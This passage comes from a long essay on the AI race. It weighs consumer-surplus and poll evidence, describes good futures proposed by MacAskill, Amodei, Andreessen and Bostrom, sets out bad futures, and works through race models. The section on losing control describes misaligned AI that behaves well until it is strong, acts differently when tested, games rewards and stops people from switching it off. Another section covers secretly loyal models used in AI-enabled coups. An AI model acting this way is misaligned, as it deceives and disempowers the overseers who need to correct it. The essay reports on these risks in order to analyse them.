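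The attribution problem arises here too. Britain fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and its population doubled between 1801 and 1851. Both would have held wages down, and wages might have fallen without the factories. On Allen's figures, the pause shows that a country can lead the world in a technology for two generations while most of its people gain little, but it doesn't show that machines made workers poorer.

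The pause may be shorter with AI. Free chatbots reach ordinary people at once, and voters can tax profits and spend the money on themselves, whereas few British workers could vote before 1867. But wages caught up in Britain because the new factories still needed workers. If AI could do nearly all the work, Allen's account would give no reason to expect wages to catch up.

### Whether people think AI is good for them

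Americans are gloomier about AI than the consumer surplus figures suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), an AP-NORC poll, found that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), from Our World in Data, compared five surveys. In one, by Quinnipiac University, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

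People outside the United States are more hopeful. In a global survey that Lynch cites, the share who were optimistic about AI's benefits rose from 52% to 59%, though 52% also said AI made them nervous. About 40% of people worldwide expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 33% of Americans. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. The United States, which has the best models, is therefore among the countries whose people least expect to benefit from them.

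A person can, without contradiction, demand $100 to give up a chatbot and wish that nobody had invented it, as the students did with TikTok. The surplus estimate measures what AI does for its user, while answers to poll questions about AI in general also reflect people's views on jobs, children, misinformation and the distant future. Most of these questions are about what people expect, which can turn out to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The answers are weak evidence of how AI has affected people's lives so far, though they are better evidence of how much AI people will tolerate.

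### Whose welfare counts

Politicians who talk about winning usually mean that their own citizens should benefit. This goal doesn't specify whether to add up citizens' gains, average them, or give priority to those who have least. It also excludes most of the people a country's AI affects.

Suppose country A offers its AI only at home, where it is worth $1,000 a year to each of 300 million people who earn $60,000. Country B gives its AI away, and it is worth $100 a year to each of 5 billion people around the world who earn $5,000.

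| | Country A's AI | Country B's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per user | $1,000 | $100 |
| Total gain | $300 billion | $500 billion |
| Gain as a share of income | 1.7% | 2% |
| Total gain, counting equal percentages equally | 5 million units | 99 million units |

A scores higher than B if only its own citizens count, unless B's citizens make up a large part of the 5 billion. If everyone counts, B scores 1.7 times as high as A in dollars. It scores 20 times as high in the last row, which uses the logarithm of income, as the HDI and Jones and Klenow do.

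A and B do not correspond neatly to the US and China. Chinese firms give away the best open-weight models, but American firms offer free chatbots to most of the world, and an American technology company's profits go to shareholders in many countries. A person in Kenya who learns to code with ChatGPT adds to the welfare that American AI creates, though not to American welfare. Counting everyone also includes people who don't use AI but suffer its side effects, such as those who live beside a data centre.

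The weight given to future people makes a still larger difference. Economists often discount later benefits. At 3% a year, a benefit in a century counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today, while at 0% it counts in full. To someone in 1800 who discounted heavily, British industrialisation would have offered most workers little, even though it made their great-grandchildren several times richer.

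Some of AI's costs to future people are modest. Lynch reports that training one large model, Grok 4, emitted an estimated 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. At $200 of damage per ton, a fairly high figure, that comes to about $15 million, which is tiny compared with a surplus of $172 billion a year.

Suppose a lasting catastrophe would cost future generations the equivalent of 1,000 years of today's world output, which is about $120 trillion a year. Raising its probability by one in a million would then do $120 billion of expected harm, about two thirds of what American consumers gain from AI in a year. Anyone who gives future people full weight would therefore care more about which country makes such a catastrophe less likely than about which country's users gain most today.

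## Good futures: what a race could be won for

Welfare figures measure what AI does for people now, but not what a society will be like in 50 or 500 years. Anyone who wants a country to win the AI race presumably hopes that victory will lead to a good future, but few people have described that future in detail. Existing descriptions differ on how people would live and on whether anyone has to win the race first.

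### Utopia and viatopia

Thomas More invented the word "utopia" in 1516 as the name of an imaginary island. The word comes from Greek words meaning "no place" and sounds like "eutopia", or "good place". More's islanders own everything in common and work six hours a day, but they also keep slaves and need permission to travel.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that any ideal society people design today will look flawed to their descendants. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he proposes a weaker aim. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life.

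MacAskill lists things that would help a society whatever its people were aiming for, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds ways of making decisions that keep many futures open and let better arguments win over time. One version of this is the "long reflection", a stable period in which people, safe from disaster, work out what kind of society would be best. He and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed this idea earlier.

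MacAskill's list includes keeping options open, but also making these arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is a mild form of lock-in. He calls the list provisional. Its practical advantage over a utopia is that people with different ideals could agree on whether the risk of war is falling, even if they could never agree on where society should end up.

### Amodei's compressed century

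Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the most detailed picture of a good future by the head of an AI company. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for days or weeks. It runs in millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and describes what it might achieve in its first five to ten years.

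Amodei asks how much each field would gain from more intelligence, since cells grow at their own speed, data may not exist, and laws and habits change slowly. He is most confident about biology, where he thinks roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, has driven more than half of all progress. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, which would bring a century's worth in a decade.

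His evidence is that the same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that the discoveries often come later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool. This evidence supports his claim about discoveries better than a claim about cures, because cures also need long trials in patients.

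He is less confident about poverty. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's 2024 income per person in five to ten years. The region's starting point is about $2,000 per person:

After 5 years: $2,000 × 1.2^5 = $5,000

After 10 years: $2,000 × 1.2^10 = $12,400

China's income was about $13,000 per person, so even ten years of growth would leave the region slightly below that level. If the region's population also grew by 2.5% a year, catching up would take about 12 years. The economic growth rate is twice what the most successful East Asian economies managed in the late 20th century. Donations couldn't replace this growth, because closing the gap for 1.3 billion people would cost about $14 trillion a year, nearly half of American GDP.

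### The plan for democracies to lead

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it could also improve propaganda and surveillance. This is why his picture includes a race. He wants a coalition of democracies to follow what he calls an "entente strategy":

1. Secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and delay rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them.
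2. Use the resulting lead to gain military superiority.
3. Offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support.
4. Isolate the remaining rivals until they do better by accepting the same offer than by competing.

He writes that if this worked, it could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have triumphed.

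In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that the plan was "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". He argued mainly that nobody knows how to control AGI, so a coalition that hurried to build it might lose power to its own systems. Amodei also takes such dangers seriously. In a sequel that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes, he doubted whether society was mature enough to handle the power AI would give it.

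The offer in step 3 is also weak because a country that turned it down could download a Chinese model and lose only about three months of progress. The coalition could bargain better with chips, since most of the world's AI compute uses American designs and a downloaded model is of little use without compute. The plan therefore depends more on who controls the hardware than on who has the best model.

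### Andreessen's growth without limit

In an October 2023 manifesto, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, attacked people who are pessimistic about technology and imagined 50 billion people settling other planets (Jones, 2023, *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*). In a podcast about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) present technology as a force for growth, progress and abundance.

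In Andreessen's account, markets reward invention, invention makes people richer, and richer people demand more inventions. He denies being a utopian, because he expects human nature to stay as it is. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) grants that Andreessen has no blueprint for society, but argues that he is utopian about the process because he assumes more technology will keep solving the problems technology creates.

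The 50 billion people are harder to explain. The world has just over 8 billion, and UN demographers expect the population to peak at around 10 billion in the 2080s. Even if it grew 1% a year, reaching 50 billion would take about 180 years. People have tended to have fewer children as they grew richer, so abundance alone would probably move the world away from his goal.

Andreessen also argues that slowing AI down would kill people whom it could have saved. He has a point, because about 60 million people die every year. But even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points, counting only people alive today. So whether delay would lead to more deaths overall depends on how much safer it would make AI, which Andreessen's argument leaves out.

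Andreessen relies on Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep very little of the value they create, which suggests that everyone else gains from letting them work freely. But innovators keep so little because rivals copy them, and a firm with a decisive strategic advantage would have no rivals and could keep far more. His argument therefore holds only if the AI race continues without a permanent winner.

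### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), published ten years after his *Superintelligence*, starts where the other two end. Bostrom assumes that everything has gone well, with safe AI, fair government and technology close to its physical limits, and asks what people would do in such a "solved world".

The familiar worry is that AI would do all the paid work. Amodei answers that people already enjoy plenty of things that earn nothing. He likes cycling up mountains and doesn't mind that others do it faster. Bostrom has a deeper worry, that much of what people do with their free time would lose its practical purpose too. If a pill gave people the fitness of a year's cycling, they would no longer need the exercise, and if a machine could raise a child better than its parents, they might wonder whether they should step aside.

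Bostrom thinks people would still have much to live for. They could feel far more pleasure than they do now and have richer experiences of beauty or understanding. They could pursue activities for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that require their own effort, as golfers do when they agree to use a club instead of putting the ball in the hole by hand. Other people could also give them purposes that a robot couldn't fulfill, such as attending a party because a friend wants them there.

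Chess gives his answer some support. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and millions of people still play. But people don't always find ways to fill their free time. When Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the Austrian village of Marienthal in the early 1930s, after its factory had closed, the villagers had more time to read but borrowed far fewer library books, and many men could hardly account for how they spent the day. The villagers were also poor and had grown up expecting to work, so Marienthal can't show how well-off people would live in a society that no longer expected them to work.

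### Surviving and flourishing

All three pictures are attractive enough that one might think avoiding disaster is the only hard part. MacAskill argues against this in a series of essays, Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025). He separates surviving, which means avoiding extinction or a similar catastrophe this century, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if people do survive. He scores the best future that people could realistically achieve as 100% and extinction as 0%. Then:

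expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with an 80% chance of surviving and a future worth 10% of the best one.

| | Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
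| The future becomes as good as possible | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

Falling short of the best future therefore loses 36 times as much value as failing to survive. With an 80% chance of survival, raising the value of the future if we survive from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction, since either change would raise the expected value to 10%.

The factor of 36 comes from multiplying two ratios. Survival is four times as likely as catastrophe (80 to 20), and the missing value is nine times the value achieved (90 to 10). Small changes in either guess change the factor a lot. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, gives a range from 1.9, for a 65% chance of surviving and a future worth 50%, to 9,801, for a 99% chance and a future worth 1%. If the chance of surviving and the future's worth were the same percentage,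 the two problems would be equally large.

The result also depends on whether one compares complete solutions or small improvements. Nobody can solve either problem completely, and an improvement of one percentage point in flourishing is worth only eight times as much as one in survival. Survival is also worth more when the future would be better. If the future were already going to be as good as possible, making survival certain would add 20 points instead of 2. Someone who expects people to create a wonderful future therefore has more reason to worry about extinction.

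Forethought also argues that worlds in need of rescue are usually bad in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, because 38 is 95% of 40. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9% on average, compared with 10% across both kinds of world. Similarly, a government that cuts corners in an AI race and barely avoids disaster probably won't use its victory well. But the numbers are invented, and a near miss can also lead people to reform. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

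MacAskill acknowledges that improving the future may be harder than ensuring survival. One foundation can pay for research on controlling AI, whereas rules on who owns other planets need agreement among many governments. If effort spent on flourishing achieved a thirty-sixth as much as effort spent on survival, the advantage of flourishing in the example would disappear. He concludes only that flourishing and survival deserve roughly similar priority.

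### Whether a wonderful future could be worth only 10%

The argument depends mostly on the figure of 10%. On MacAskill's scale, a future worth 10% is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live happily and freely, war has ended and nature has recovered. Most people would surely refuse to swap it for a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the best possible future. Anyone who would also refuse at 50-50 odds values the common-sense utopia at more than 50% of the best future. If it is worth 50%, the factor of 36 falls to 4. If it is worth 90%, extinction becomes the larger problem, by more than two to one.

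MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that such intuitions may be wrong, partly because people can't imagine how much larger the future could be. If twice as many good lives are twice as valuable, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. But on the same view, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They acknowledge that this can seem fanatical. They argue that a near-best future is also hard to reach on most views that put an upper limit on value.

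Their more persuasive argument is that one mistake can spoil a society even if its members see nothing wrong. Many people in the past accepted slavery. People in a future utopia might own conscious computer programs and treat them as tools, or leave no room for whatever makes life worth living and still feel content.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how much one flaw could matter by scoring a society from 0 to 1 on several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiplying the scores. A society that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.74, but a product of only 0.07. If all five scores are drawn at random, the average future is worth only about 3% of the best possible one.

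That last number depends on how finely one divides up what matters. Counting "happiness" as two factors, pleasure and freedom from pain, would halve the average without changing anything about the world. The multiplication therefore illustrates how a single flaw could ruin a future, but it is not evidence for any particular percentage.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a published reply, points out another gap. A product of positive numbers can never be negative, but the future could be worse than extinction if people spread suffering animals or mistreated digital minds across the galaxy. Giving humanity more power would then make it worse still. MacAskill says his series doesn't oppose work on such risks, but the supplement assumes that the future is good on average. If the future were worth −10%, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −8% to −10%. The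 reply also questions whether anyone can predict how today's actions will affect a world with superintelligence. For example, a space treaty signed now might block a better one later.

### Three objections to planning a perfect society

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued against aiming at a perfect society. He thought a government that rebuilds all of society changes so many things at once that it can't tell which change caused a bad result. People will also disagree about the ideal, and since no experiment can settle the disagreement, the planners end up using force. Popper wanted reformers to tackle the worst existing evils one by one and learn from their mistakes, which he called piecemeal engineering. The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is a good example, because the hospitals changed one thing and kept a comparison group.

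MacAskill, writing for Forethought, objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and that solving the most urgent ones first doesn't help a government choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to make it safer. He is right that Popper's method fails when the first mistake could leave no chance to correct it. But Popper's point about learning is still a reason not to race, because a country trying to stay three months ahead has little time to find out what it got wrong.

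Isaiah Berlin made a different objection in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He held that genuine values, such as liberty and equality, conflict, and that there is no common scale for weighing one against another. In his view, no society could fully achieve all of them, even in theory.

Amodei ends his essay by suggesting that people's basic feelings about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy all lead towards the same kind of society. But he also gives a counterexample, in which some people may refuse AI-based medicine or education and fall far behind, so a government would have to choose between letting an underclass form and forcing treatment on people. He rejects force and hopes that few people will opt out, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it. Berlin's view is also a problem for MacAskill's percentages, because if nobody can weigh freedom against happiness,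 "10% of the best future" has no definite meaning, though one can still say that some futures are dreadful.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that because people have different ideals, no single community could be best for everyone. He proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, whether religious, socialist or commercial, and anyone may leave. A minimal state protects people from violence and otherwise leaves the communities alone.

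The freedom to leave gives little protection to children, who don't choose where they grow up, or to anybody with nowhere to go. AI could make the second problem worse. In Nozick's model, communities compete for members because each new member contributes something. If machines did all the work, a person without property might have nothing to offer, and no community would need to treat them well to attract them. His framework would then need some guaranteed income or share of ownership. Nozick would have found that hard to accept, because he regarded taxing earnings as close to forced labour.

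### Whether a good future needs a winner

The pictures differ greatly in how much they depend on a victory.

| Picture | Does somebody have to win? | Does it matter who? | What must a winner do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on health and poverty | No | Only if the winner withholds treatments | Help poor countries use them |
| Amodei on peace and government | Yes, a coalition of democracies | Yes | Share the benefits and remain democratic |
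| Andreessen | No | Yes, since a winner could shut down competition | Let rivals back in |
| Bostrom | No, he starts after the hard problems are solved | Yes, if the winner controls everyone's income | Support people who can't earn a living |
| MacAskill's viatopia | No | Yes | Let others share in decisions and keep options open |
| Nozick | No, but somebody must protect the right to leave | Yes | Protect that right and otherwise hold back |

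Only Amodei's plan for peace and government requires a winner. In most of the other good futures, a winner is mainly a danger, because it could take away the competition, choice or open debate they depend on.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the first generation to settle other star systems might claim nearly all the resources that people will ever reach. If those resources went to whoever arrived first, the AI race would have a finish line after all. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but nobody has had to enforce it against a country able to settle other star systems.

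If somebody wins the race, a good outcome depends on the winner giving up part of what it has gained. Amodei compares his proposal for sharing AI to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the US helped other countries use nuclear technology from the 1950s. The precedent is encouraging in that the US did share a technology in which it led. But India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the US. Sharing powerful AI could likewise arm the countries that receive it.

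At the time, the US also wanted other countries on its side against the Soviet Union, which gave it a selfish reason to be generous. A coalition trying to win the AI race has the same reason, but only until it wins. It could make its promise more believable by giving other countries chips or a say over its most powerful systems in advance, but either step would reduce its lead.

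## Bad futures that a winner could still end up in

An AI race could end badly if the winner keeps everything for itself, but there are several other bad outcomes in which the winning country's own people are among the victims. These could happen while their country has the best models, the largest market share and the fastest growth, and in some cases that success would help cause the disaster.

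### Losing control of the winning system

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of racing: a rival may pull ahead, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried only the first two.

The control problem begins in training, because developers reward a system for doing what they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that aims to help people and one that aims for high ratings will both give helpful answers, until the second finds an easier way to get high ratings. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its developers meant to give it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and compute and less interference, so a misaligned system would have reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it was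 not hostile to them. It would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop them.

Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often recognize tests and sometimes act differently as a result. They also cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards. Neither finding shows that a system has long-term plans of its own, and experts disagree about how likely such plans are. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

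A misaligned system that behaved well while it was weak would still attract customers. Its maker could lead in market share, funding and revenue until the system was powerful enough not to depend on customers, so those figures would not reveal the misalignment.

### A coup with AI in place of soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a danger that remains even if AI does exactly what its controllers want. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and these can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need far fewer people. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

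- A head of state replaces officials and troops with AI systems that obey their leader even when the leader breaks the law.
- Somebody inside an AI company secretly trains a model to serve them. Models help to build their successors, so the hidden loyalty could spread to later ones, including those the company sells to the army.
- A few people get sole use of AI far better than anybody else's, and use it to plan a takeover, break into computer systems or design weapons.

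Being far ahead in AI can make a coup easier. If several firms have equally good models, they can inspect one another's products and help resist a coup. A government that merged its best laboratories into a single secret project to beat China would remove that protection. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

The country could go on leading in funding, market share and growth after the coup, because its new rulers would have good reason to keep the data centres running. Davidson and colleagues recommend letting outsiders check models for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Both are harder in a race, because they mean showing more people the secrets that whoever is ahead wants to protect.

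### Surveillance without informants

Repressive states have usually needed many helpers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and 180,000 informants, together one for every 60 people. Even so, they could read only a fraction of what people wrote.

AI could read nearly everything people write and say. Suppose each person writes and says 10,000 words a day, or about 13,000 tokens, and a small model can read a million tokens for 10 cents. Reading one person's words would then cost about 47 cents a year, and reading those of 1.4 billion people would cost about $660 million. Recording the conversations and acting on the results would cost much more, but the state would no longer need many informants, who might change sides.

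Surveillance might also help lock in a totalitarian regime. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments have tended to soften when a leader died and the successors no longer believed in the system, as happened after Stalin and Mao. People could also see that freer countries were richer. An AI system trained on a dead leader's aims could watch the successors for signs of doubt, and a country that had won a decisive strategic advantage could leave its people no freer country to compare it with.

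Such a state could lead in adoption because everyone would have to use its AI. Fear tends to discourage invention, which would normally slow the state's growth, but that would matter less if AI did most of the research.

### Rich countries that no longer need their people

Two other accounts involve neither a coup nor an AI that defies human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't work without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, people can no longer exert pressure by refusing to cooperate.

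People could lose control to AI without anyone intending it, because each change makes the next harder to resist. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that lets AI make decisions faster. A government that depends on the second firm's taxes has reason to protect it, and the firm can use AI to influence voters and laws.

GDP could keep rising while total wages fall, so a country judged only by its growth rate would look very successful. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them in wages. Later it produces 400 but pays only 5% of them, or 20, in wages. Output has quadrupled while wages have fallen by two thirds.

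Falling wages alone don't prove that people have lost control, because shareholders would be richer and voters could tax the gains and share them out. If everybody had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, they might also notice the danger early. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that noticing isn't enough if any country that slows down falls behind. Their argument is therefore strongest when countries compete fiercely and can't agree on common rules.

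Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) focuses on what powerful people would want. The name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that a government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them than one funded by their taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect everywhere, because states and companies would earn their money from machines. Individual income and payroll taxes now supply more than 80% of US federal revenue. If taxes on AI companies supplied most of it instead, Congress would depend much more on those companies and less on workers.

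Researchers dispute the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its people still benefit from the oil. In the UAE, citizens receive generous benefits but can't vote out their rulers. The rulers of a country that leads in AI could likewise treat people well even when they no longer need them, but those people would have little protection if the rulers changed their minds.

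### War started by the side that is behind

The leader in an AI race may also provoke an attack. States that feared a rival was about to become much stronger have sometimes gone to war while they still had a chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues think AI could produce this fear more easily than older weapons did, because governments can count aircraft and missiles but can't count the abilities of an AI system. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each decide that it would win. One might not know that hackers had already compromised its weapons. If both had handed decisions to AI to save time, they would have less chance to discover the mistake.

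There are good reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. But the US did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The most likely place for a crisis is Taiwan, which China claims and which both China and the US depend on for chips.

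A war could start with an attack on whoever leads in AI capability and funding, and that lead might be the reason for the attack.

| Path | Who ends up in power | Could the victim still be first in share, funding or growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | The AI | Yes, until it acts |
| AI-enabled coup | A few people | Yes, even afterwards |
| Lasting surveillance | The existing rulers | Yes, though fear might slow growth |
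| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Yes, and fast growth is part of the process |
| Intelligence curse | The state and the owners of AI | Yes, without much help from its citizens |
| War | Possibly nobody | Only until the war starts |

### Why racers cut corners

A laboratory that worried about these outcomes could spend more time on safety, but a rival might then finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this problem into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team starts with a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows it down:

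score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the danger depends only on how careful that team was:

chance of disaster = 1 − winner's safety

Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

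Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1.

1. Both start with complete safety. A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.5, so A would win with no risk.
2. B gains nothing by losing, so it cuts its safety to 0.65. Its score rises to −0.15, which would give it the victory with a 35% chance of disaster.
3. A cuts its own safety to 0.9, scores −0.1 and is ahead again.
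4. They keep undercutting each other until B has no safety left to cut and scores 0.5. A can stay just ahead with a safety of almost 0.3.

A wins, as it would have done at the start, but the chance of disaster has risen from 0 to 70%.

With less enmity, B gives up earlier. If enmity is 0.5 and A's safety is 0.6, B can expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from letting A win. To overtake A, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would leave it with less than that. B therefore stops, and the chance of disaster is 40%. The general rule for two teams that know each other's capability is:

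chance of disaster = 1 − (leader's lead / enmity)

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can afford complete safety.

| A's lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Extra teams make the race closer. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap between the top two from 1/3 to 1/6. With full enmity, this raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

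Knowing how capable each team is can also make disaster more likely. If two fully hostile teams knew neither their own capability nor their rival's, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%, compared with 67% if they knew both. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead.

Nobody can measure a real laboratory's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that safety work only slows a team down, that the first AI ends the contest, and that a team can't sell anything before then. Its most questionable assumption is that a hostile team would consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster that might kill everyone, including the team.

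### When holding back is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two countries choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on expert surveys, while a country that pauses has no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and, if the winner takes everything, 0 to the rival. Losing control is worth −C to both countries, where C can be as large as one likes.

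Suppose the countries are equally capable. If one races while the other pauses, their formula gives the racer an 82% chance of winning, at a fairly low setting for how much luck matters. With C at 3, a country can expect:

| Its choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Both countries do best if both pause, but if one races, the other does better by racing too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust".

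If C is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does. If it is above about 8.9, pausing is better even if the rival races. Between these values, the better choice depends on what each country expects the other to do. A country gains from a mutual pause if it thinks the loss in going from a rival's victory to a disaster is at least 1.6 times as large as the loss in going from its own victory to its rival's. Anyone who thinks superintelligence might kill everybody, and that life under the rival would be bearable, should easily accept that it is.

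Two other things favour a pause. If a loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, the limits fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the role of luck lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a country's chances.

A large lead can give the leader a reason to pause without giving the follower one. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. With C at 2, the leader does better by pausing, whatever the follower does, but the follower still does better by racing because that is its only real chance of winning. A responsible leader can therefore end up in a race with a reckless follower. Neither a stronger warning to the leader nor a bigger lead would solve this.

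If both countries "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely. The model therefore supports slow and careful development, and it simply assumes that careful development works. Each country also chooses only once, so neither can watch for cheating and respond.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls and policies from 2023 and 2024, including President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Another of the seven, Leonard Dung, co-wrote *Triple Risk* and *Against racing to AGI*, so the three papers are not independent support for the same conclusion.

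### The case that losing to a rival is worse

Some people accept much of this and still want their country to race. Their strongest argument is the fear that China's government could use a decisive advantage to impose surveillance rule on everybody permanently. Aschenbrenner added in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on safety, while a country level with its rival could not. The Armstrong model supports him on this point, since a larger lead lowers the risk.

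As a rough calculation, suppose racing would raise a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, but also raise the chance of disaster from 5% to 15%. Suppose also that its own victory is worth 100, a rival's victory 20 and a disaster 0.

Hold back: 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57

Race: 0.85 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 71

Racing is better, and it remains better unless a rival's victory is worth more than about 67. But this assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If the rival speeds up too, each side is back to a 50% chance and the chance of disaster is still at least 15%:

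Both race: 0.85 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 51

That is worse than the 57 they started with. The argument for racing therefore depends on leaving the rival behind, or on believing that it will race anyway. If the rival will race anyway, holding back alone would give up victories without adding much safety.

Rendall and colleagues question several assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let the US reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a war without doing more damage than the US could tolerate. The American government would have to use its lead to work on safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would do. The US would also have to stay democratic. If AI helped an American president rule for life, Americans would live under a dictatorship even though their country had won the race.

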